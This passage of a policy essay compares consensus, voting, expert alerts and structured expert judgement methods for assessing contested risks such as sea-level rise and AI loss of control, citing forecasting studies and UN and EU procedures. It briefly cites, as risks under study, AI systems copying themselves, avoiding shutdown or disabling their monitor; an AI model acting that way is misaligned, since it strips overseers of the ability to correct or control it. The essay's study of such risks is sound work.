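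Still, the final mandate doesn't show that most of the conference had wanted more. The Assembly's votes record each country's position. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### Whom a majority text binds

The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons don't legally bind anyone. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, whatever the rule for adopting it. The same is true of the convention's own protocols, which each party accepts separately. Russia could therefore have let the negotiations go ahead and refused to join the result. Instead it fought over the word "negotiate", which suggests that it expected a treaty to put some pressure on it even if it didn't join.

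States have adopted treaties that were blocked under consensus by putting them to a vote in the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Five days later the Assembly adopted the whole text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China, a major arms exporter that had abstained, joined in 2020. The two largest exporters did not join. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

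Ratification rules can also restore a veto after the vote. When India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. However, the treaty comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

In 2025 the Assembly voted on a subject closer to frontier AI, the use of AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, that human control and oversight of these systems be maintained. A consensus rule would have kept this demand out of any joint text, so voting preserved a statement about a catastrophic risk. But the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, France and Britain, which are among the governments that would have to act on it.

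Countries can vote against a text while supporting its main idea. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although in 2022 they had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to something else in the text, or to the Assembly instructing them on the subject. Readers can't tell which from the vote count alone.

Some bodies require outvoted members to comply. An EU government that loses a vote on a law must still apply it, because member states accepted majority voting in advance and courts can enforce the result. The EU can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. A majority of governments has much less power over objectors if it lacks an agreed voting rule, courts or a market the objectors need. A frontier AI treaty adopted over American or Chinese objections could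 still restrict sales in the countries that joined, but it probably couldn't stop a dangerous training run elsewhere.

### Two designs for a UN panel

A scientific report doesn't need ratification, so overruling a government has less serious consequences than it does in arms control. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) relied on this in the Oxford proposal for a UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They suggested that 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government should write an annual report. A council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly, would then approve it.

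The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the governments, or 27 of 40, voted to change it. A government that wanted to weaken a warning about loss of control would need 26 others to vote with it, whereas a single government can hold up a sentence in the climate panel's line-by-line approval. Any government could still footnote its dissent. Morse and colleagues wanted votes partly because an annual report leaves much less time for bargaining than the climate panel has.

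The protection is incomplete because approving the whole report would also take 27 votes if the council couldn't reach consensus. Fourteen governments acting together could therefore refuse to approve it until the others agreed to soften the warning. The council could fix this by letting the experts publish their version if it failed to approve one by a fixed date.

Morse and colleagues also proposed a norm that the report include "all credible positions on an issue". An expert who finds loss of control far-fetched would then have to accept only that informed colleagues have serious reasons to worry about it. But the experts would still adopt the annual report by consensus, so one of them might refuse to accept that a position was credible. A simple remedy would be to include any position that, say, three of the experts support. The proposed advisory council for industry has a similar weakness.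 It could add a footnote only if all its members agreed, so one developer could stop the others from confirming a danger they had all seen.

The panel the UN created has no council of governments. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN says their findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". No government can amend the report or add a footnote to it. This protects a contested warning from political editing better than the Oxford design would, but governments that reject the warning cannot explain why in the report.

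Governments had their main chance to object in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

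The Assembly had created the panel by consensus six months earlier. If the appointments had also required consensus, the United States could have left the panel without members and so prevented the July report. Voting removed that obstacle, but the result was less impressive as a sign of worldwide support, since 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote.

The Secretary-General's choice of candidates mattered more than the vote. More than 2,600 people applied, and governments received a list with exactly as many names as there were seats. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. Because governments voted once on the whole list, Ukraine couldn't vote against that person alone. Separate votes would have allowed this, but would also have let a majority remove scientists whose views it disliked.

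### Triggers that start an inquiry

A body can require broad agreement to reach conclusions but much less to open an investigation. The US Supreme Court normally needs five of its nine justices to decide a case, but only four to hear it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any single party can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the convention's 41-member council can stop it only if three-quarters of the members vote to do so within 12 hours.

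A procedure may go unused even if it is easy to trigger. In the convention's first 25 years, no party demanded such an inspection, perhaps because accusing another government of hiding chemical weapons can seriously damage diplomatic relations. A group of independent scientists may find it easier to raise an alarm.

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to fall under the rules on systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

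The Commission must inform the board of national representatives before it acts, but it doesn't need their approval. It can then demand documents from the developer, test the model, and ask for measures that range from reducing the risk to withdrawing the model from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also do nothing, since the Act permits but doesn't require it to respond to an alert.

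Alerts suit contested risks because their standard of evidence is low. One expert might put the chance that a model can disable its monitor at 40%, and another at 2%. They would not agree on a sentence describing the danger, but both could agree that somebody should investigate. Suppose an investigation costs €1 million and would prevent a €1 billion loss if the danger were real. It is worth doing whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%, so even the expert who puts it at 2% should vote for it.

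Members of the EU panel must be independent of AI developers, which keeps the companies that would pay for a safeguard out of the decision. The panel could still issue too many alerts. If the first ten are false alarms, officials may give little attention to the eleventh, and developers will have spent time on tests that found nothing. The panel could limit this risk by asking members for a probability along with their vote, and by reporting afterwards how each alert turned out.

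### When the count is public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The public record shows each member's name, vote and explanation. The FDA then makes its own decision.

The votes influence the FDA but do not bind it. Daval and colleagues (2023) compared committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions. The agency approved 97% of the drugs that committees had supported and turned down 67% of those they had opposed. Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, because the committees and the agency look at much the same evidence.

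Publishing the vote count makes it harder for an agency to obscure how far it has departed from its advisers' advice. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether one positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds, and three members of the committee resigned.

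The way members cast their votes also matters. FDA committees used to vote aloud in turn, so later voters knew what earlier ones had chosen. Newham and Midjord found evidence in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* that some members followed the colleagues who had voted before them. The FDA switched to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s. Members now vote before explaining their choices, which gives a lone dissenter less chance to lose courage after hearing how others voted.

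Named votes also let outsiders look for bias. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied almost 1,400 FDA committee members over 15 years. Those with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review voted for it 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such tendency. The companies may have hired experts who already thought well of their products, so the money didn't necessarily change anyone's vote. Outsiders couldn't have detected this pattern from reports that gave only the committee's agreed view.

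An AI panel that kept its members' names confidential to protect them from reprisals could still give the names to an independent auditor, who would publish how members' votes related to their financial interests.

### Packed committees and outvoted minorities

Majority rule makes the choice of members more important, because whoever appoints more than half of them can control the result. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed replacements. That December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The three objections were recorded, but the committee still lacked the judgment of the experts who had been dismissed.

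Consensus doesn't solve this problem. If a panel of 40 must be unanimous, a company can block a warning by influencing only one member, whereas under majority rule it would have to win over as many as 20. But unanimity protects better against false reassurance. A company that controlled 21 seats could make a majority-rule panel declare a dangerous model safe, while a single honest member could prevent this on a panel that had to be unanimous.

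A majority can also drop a contested risk without any outside influence. If 15 of the 40 members think loss of control is plausible within ten years and 25 don't, a sentence calling it plausible would be voted down. Under consensus, the 15 could have held out for a compromise, so the text adopted by vote may be weaker than the one a long negotiation would have produced. The panel can fix much of this problem by reporting the 25 to 15 vote and printing the rejected sentence.

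The panel could also set different thresholds for warnings and reassurances. It might include a warning if 14 of its 40 members supported it, but require 27 votes to call the same risk negligible. Both statements could pass only if someone voted for both. This rule would let in more false warnings than a simple majority would, so it suits only risks where missing a real danger is much worse than worrying about a false one.

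## Structured disagreement among experts

In structured disagreement, organisers ask each expert separately how likely a danger is, publish the spread of estimates, and try to find out why they differ. A vote shows only how many members reject a sentence. Because the experts don't have to accept a common text, none of them can remove a risk by objecting to it.

### Testing the experts first

The most formal version is structured expert judgement. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed its best-known form, the classical model, which has four steps:

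1. The organisers choose the quantities they want to know. They also write calibration questions from the same field, to which they know the answers and the experts don't.
2. Each expert privately gives three numbers for every quantity: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The organisers score each expert on the calibration questions and turn the scores into weights.
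4. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the quantities they want to know.

If an expert's probabilities are accurate, out of 20 true answers about one should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains that the calibration score is a p-value, roughly the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can look well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

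Here is how three imaginary experts might do on 20 questions.

| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Bolder | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Overconfident | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 3.0 | 0% |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside 12 of their 20 ranges. If the cautious expert thinks there is a 10% chance that melting ice sheets will raise sea level by more than a metre, and the overconfident expert thinks 2%, an average that gives the cautious expert more weight is about 8%, and neither has to persuade the other.

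### The ice-sheet study

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019) applied this method to the part of sea-level rise that the IPCC had left out of its main range in 2007. Two of its authors, Oppenheimer and Kopp, had also written about how the IPCC handled that risk.

The team questioned 22 experts about Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions, about how much snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would each change Greenland's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C.

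The experts also judged whether an extreme result for one process would make extremes in the others more likely. Such dependence can matter more than any single estimate. If three processes each have a 5% chance of being extreme and are independent, the chance of all three being extreme is one in 8,000. If the same conditions drive all three, it could be as high as one in 20.

| Warming | Median ice-sheet contribution by 2100 | 95th percentile |
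|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The 95th percentile for sea-level rise in the 5 °C case was more than 2 metres, including the effects of expanding sea water and melting glaciers. By 2200, the ice sheets alone could add 7.5 metres at the 95th percentile.

Writing in Resources, Cooke, another co-author of the study, compares these results with the IPCC's 2013 report. For a similar emissions path, the IPCC's median for the ice sheets was 19 cm and the study's was 49 cm. At the 83rd percentile, the top of the IPCC's "likely" range, the figures were 35 cm and 102 cm. Cooke argues that people who have to agree will concentrate on likely outcomes, because agreeing on unlikely ones is harder.

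The experts in the 2019 study also had five more years of research to draw on, which explains some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Bamber and Aspinall's 2013 study used the same method and already produced higher estimates than the IPCC's report from the same year.

Higher estimates aren't necessarily better. The experts gave their answers when the 2016 study on collapsing ice cliffs was still recent. If Lipscomb and colleagues are right that scientists can now rule out a total rise of much more than 1.5 metres by 2100, the 2-metre figure was too high. The IPCC used the study in 2021, but only for its low-confidence projection.

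### Do good test scores carry over?

About 40% of the experts in the ice-sheet study passed the calibration test, a typical share, so the combined result depended on eight or nine people. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weighting gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly, and whether it works on questions other than those used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) replied that the second issue was the most important, and acknowledged that the calibration score of the weighted combination often changes by a factor of two or three when analysts drop one of ten questions.

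Later evidence mostly supports Cooke. In 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, and in 26 when tested on questions held back for the purpose. But the held-back questions also had known answers, and someone who accurately estimates last year's ice loss may have no special insight into an ice sheet that behaves in a way nobody has observed.

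Weighting experts by performance can also remove a severe risk from the combined estimate. If the only expert who expects an ice sheet to collapse does badly on the calibration questions, their estimate gets no weight, even if it rests on a physical process the others overlooked. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the individual estimates and an equally weighted result beside the main one.

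The results also depend on how analysts process the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal proposed a different way of combining the estimates in the 2013 ice-sheet study, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* shows that projections for Antarctica depend considerably on the shape analysts assume for the experts' distributions, especially at the extremes. The three numbers each expert gives don't show whether someone whose 95th percentile is 178 cm thinks the worst case is 2 metres or 5.

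### Delphi with and without a target

Delphi surveys, in which experts revise anonymous answers after reading one another's reasons, do not use calibration questions. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and many organisers have used it to bring experts closer to agreement. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the "policy Delphi", a version meant to draw out the strongest opposing views instead.

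Experts' answers can converge because they learned something or because they didn't want to be outliers. Anonymity removes the pressure of being watched by a senior colleague, but experts who see a chart showing that nearly everyone else chose 2% still feel some pressure to conform. If the organisers stop only when the answers agree, the process keeps many of the problems of a consensus meeting.

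*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* combines the two approaches. It sets a consensus threshold for some questions but not for severity. For each risk, its experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Without new precautions, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

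The experts mostly agreed on typical severity, with scores clustering around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. A consensus threshold for severity could therefore have produced agreement on moderate harm while leaving out their estimates of catastrophic harm.

The study also distinguishes between kinds of disagreement. Experts disagreed about who is vulnerable to a risk largely because they lacked evidence, which more research could supply, but they disagreed about who is responsible for it largely because their values differed. For example, no experiment can settle whether a company that provides computing power deserves blame for what its customers build.

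### Eighty hours with the other side

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, organised one on AI in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

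The table gives the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
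| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap hardly closed, and many who changed their estimates said the arguments weren't the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap persisted. Both sides agreed that very capable AI was coming, and they were fairly close on whether it would eventually do severe harm. They disagreed mostly about how soon, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

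Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. In an example that accompanies the Forecasting Research Institute's data, a deadly cyberattack is a bad crux for someone who puts the risk at 3% and would still do so after the attack. Suppose instead that this person gives the attack a 15% chance and would raise their estimate to 10% if it happened. They should then lower it to about 1.8% if it doesn't, because the two estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 3%.

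One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The two sides were mostly waiting for different evidence. The worried experts' main cruxes concerned research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics were looking for evidence of lethal technologies, or of AI harmfully seeking power in practice.

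The two sides also started from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree* likewise traced much of the dispute to differences over cause and effect.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers another explanation, based on a survey of 111 AI experts. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and another saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Ignorance may account for some scepticism, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and only about 10% of those invited took part. The superforecasters also barely changed their views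 after spending 80 hours on the subject, which suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation.

The collaboration can't show how divided the field is, because the organisers picked people who strongly disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had suggested some of the worried experts. But the collaboration does show how a common text could hide large disagreements. All 22 participants might have accepted a sentence saying that AI could eventually do severe harm, although one group's estimate for this century was more than 160 times the other's.

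### Panels that keep asking

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a larger panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) separates two sources of uncertainty: how unsure each expert is, and how much the experts differ. The total variance is the sum of the two:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within experts} + \text{variance between their means}$$

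Suppose one expert expects some AI capability in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each expert's forecast is 25, and so is the variance between the experts, so the combined forecast has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about seven years. Each source also accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. A report that gave only the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

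In mid-2026 a panel of experts forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median forecast for two scenarios.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
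| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Asking about each scenario separately helps show where experts differ. If these were the only two scenarios, an expert who accepted the figures in the table and gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 2.8%. Another who accepted the same figures but gave rapid progress an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. They would disagree only about the speed of progress, which they can watch from year to year.

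Repeated surveys also show how quickly opinions change. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, though on average both groups expected a larger impact the second time.

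A badly worded question can produce misleading numbers. In one early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario had come true, but reported the answers as the scenario's probability. Someone certain that the scenario won't happen might still expect a fifth of the panel to say that it did, and so answer 20%. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

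In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study from the institute on whether AI progress might soon speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Readers learn much more from these two figures than from a statement that experts disagree.

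The report also describes four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. It calls all four plausible without saying how plausible each is. On loss of control, where numbers would be most useful, Bengio and colleagues list the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the main gaps in the evidence.

### Opponents write down what they share

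In April 2025 two widely read publications made opposite predictions about AI. "AI 2027" described how AI might automate AI research and then transform the world within years. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three "AI 2027" authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, which listed 11 points on which they agreed.

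Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them.

| Subject | What both sides accept | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, but would not be a normal technology if it came within a decade | The "AI 2027" authors' median dates run from 2030 to 2035. The others expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
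| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on systems much more capable than people |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic | Whether automation would cause an explosion in capabilities or run into real-world bottlenecks |

They also agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test the developers' systems, governments should build up technical expertise, and nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

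The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after talking to both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. This is a consensus text, since any of them could have refused to sign. But it states each side's reservations next to the shared claims, and nobody had to weaken a prediction to reach agreement. They kept a severe and contested risk in the text by agreeing that secret progress could be catastrophic, without deciding whether an explosion in capabilities is likely.

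The list is less useful for costly measures. The article doesn't propose a ban on training more capable models, which would cost much more than audits and disclosure. The list also leaves out some of the hardest disputes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the "AI 2027" side, argues against the idea that society can put "speculative" risks in a separate, low-priority category. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing loss of control has to take a position on this.

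### Choosing between two distributions

A government that receives two incompatible estimates still has to make one decision, and averaging the estimates can give the wrong answer. If half the experts expect the sea to rise by 0.5 metres and the other half expect 2 metres, a wall built for 1.25 metres will be either much too high or much too low.

It is often better to test each possible measure against both estimates. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a safeguard would halve its probability. Using the adversarial collaboration's estimates of 0.12% and 20%, the safeguard is worth $6 billion if the sceptics are right and $1 trillion if the worried experts are. If it costs $1 billion, the government should buy it either way.

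If the safeguard costs $100 billion, the disagreement matters a great deal. Let w be the probability that the worried experts are right. In billions of dollars, the safeguard breaks even when

$$1000w + 6(1-w) = 100$$

which gives w ≈ 9.5%. The government therefore doesn't have to decide which side is right, only whether the worried experts have more than about a one in ten chance of being right. That is still a difficult judgment, and politicians will probably make it partly on the basis of their values. But the calculation forces them to make it openly, whereas drafters who settle on a phrase like "possible severe risks" have avoided it.

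The sums leave out a lot. A safeguard might work in one side's scenario and fail in the other's, and nobody can reliably put a monetary value on human extinction. The government can also act in stages, by buying the cheap safeguard now and preparing the expensive one in case a crux such as METR's resolves toward higher risk. This is safe only if the expensive safeguard would be ready in time.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert might assign 5% of their confidence to the risk occurring and 60% to it not occurring, and leave 35% uncommitted, so the probability could be anywhere between 5% and 40%. Another expert who has studied the risk thoroughly might put it between 9% and 11%. Both might say 10% if asked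 for a single number, but the first would have much more reason to fund research.

### What the numbers can't guarantee

Publishing a spread of estimates prevents a veto from excluding a severe risk, but only if the organisers ask about the risk and can measure it. The Delphi study asked experts how severe harm to AI systems themselves might be, but they struggled to answer because its harm scale covered only people and institutions. The study therefore left this risk out of its charts and moved the results to the supplementary materials. Similarly, the 2007 sea-level total left out faster ice flow because its authors had no method they could defend.

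Publishing a probability is also easier than adopting a safeguard. The Delphi experts said how likely each catastrophe was and who was responsible for preventing it, but they weren't asked which precautions would work or what those would cost. Companies might have fought much harder over those answers. The comparison with a common text is therefore fairest for scientific assessments, which commit nobody to anything. In that comparison, the published spread preserves more of the high end of the estimates than a common text does.

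The choice of experts affects the result at least as much as it does on a committee. Some of the Delphi experts had nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks they knew about. People often specialise in a danger because it worries them. Superforecasters bring a different bias. Many earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, for which assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy.

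Their record on AI is poor so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity, and it checked the short-term predictions in September 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred, and experts had also badly underestimated progress. The newer panel may have made the same mistake in spring 2026. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, a software task that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported a model that could already manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

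Errors of this kind don't show that the worried experts are right about extinction, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about how dangerous it is. Estimates of rare events are also hard to check, and an existential catastrophe could happen only once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If that is correct, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. So if none of them happened, that would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

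The decimals can make the estimates look more reliable than they are. The Delphi study's 95% confidence interval for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true risk probably lies in that range, because all of the experts could share the same mistake. How each study defines catastrophe matters as much. The panel's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress, but the panel defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study also counted losses of $100 billion. A briefing that cites either percentage should therefore include its definition.
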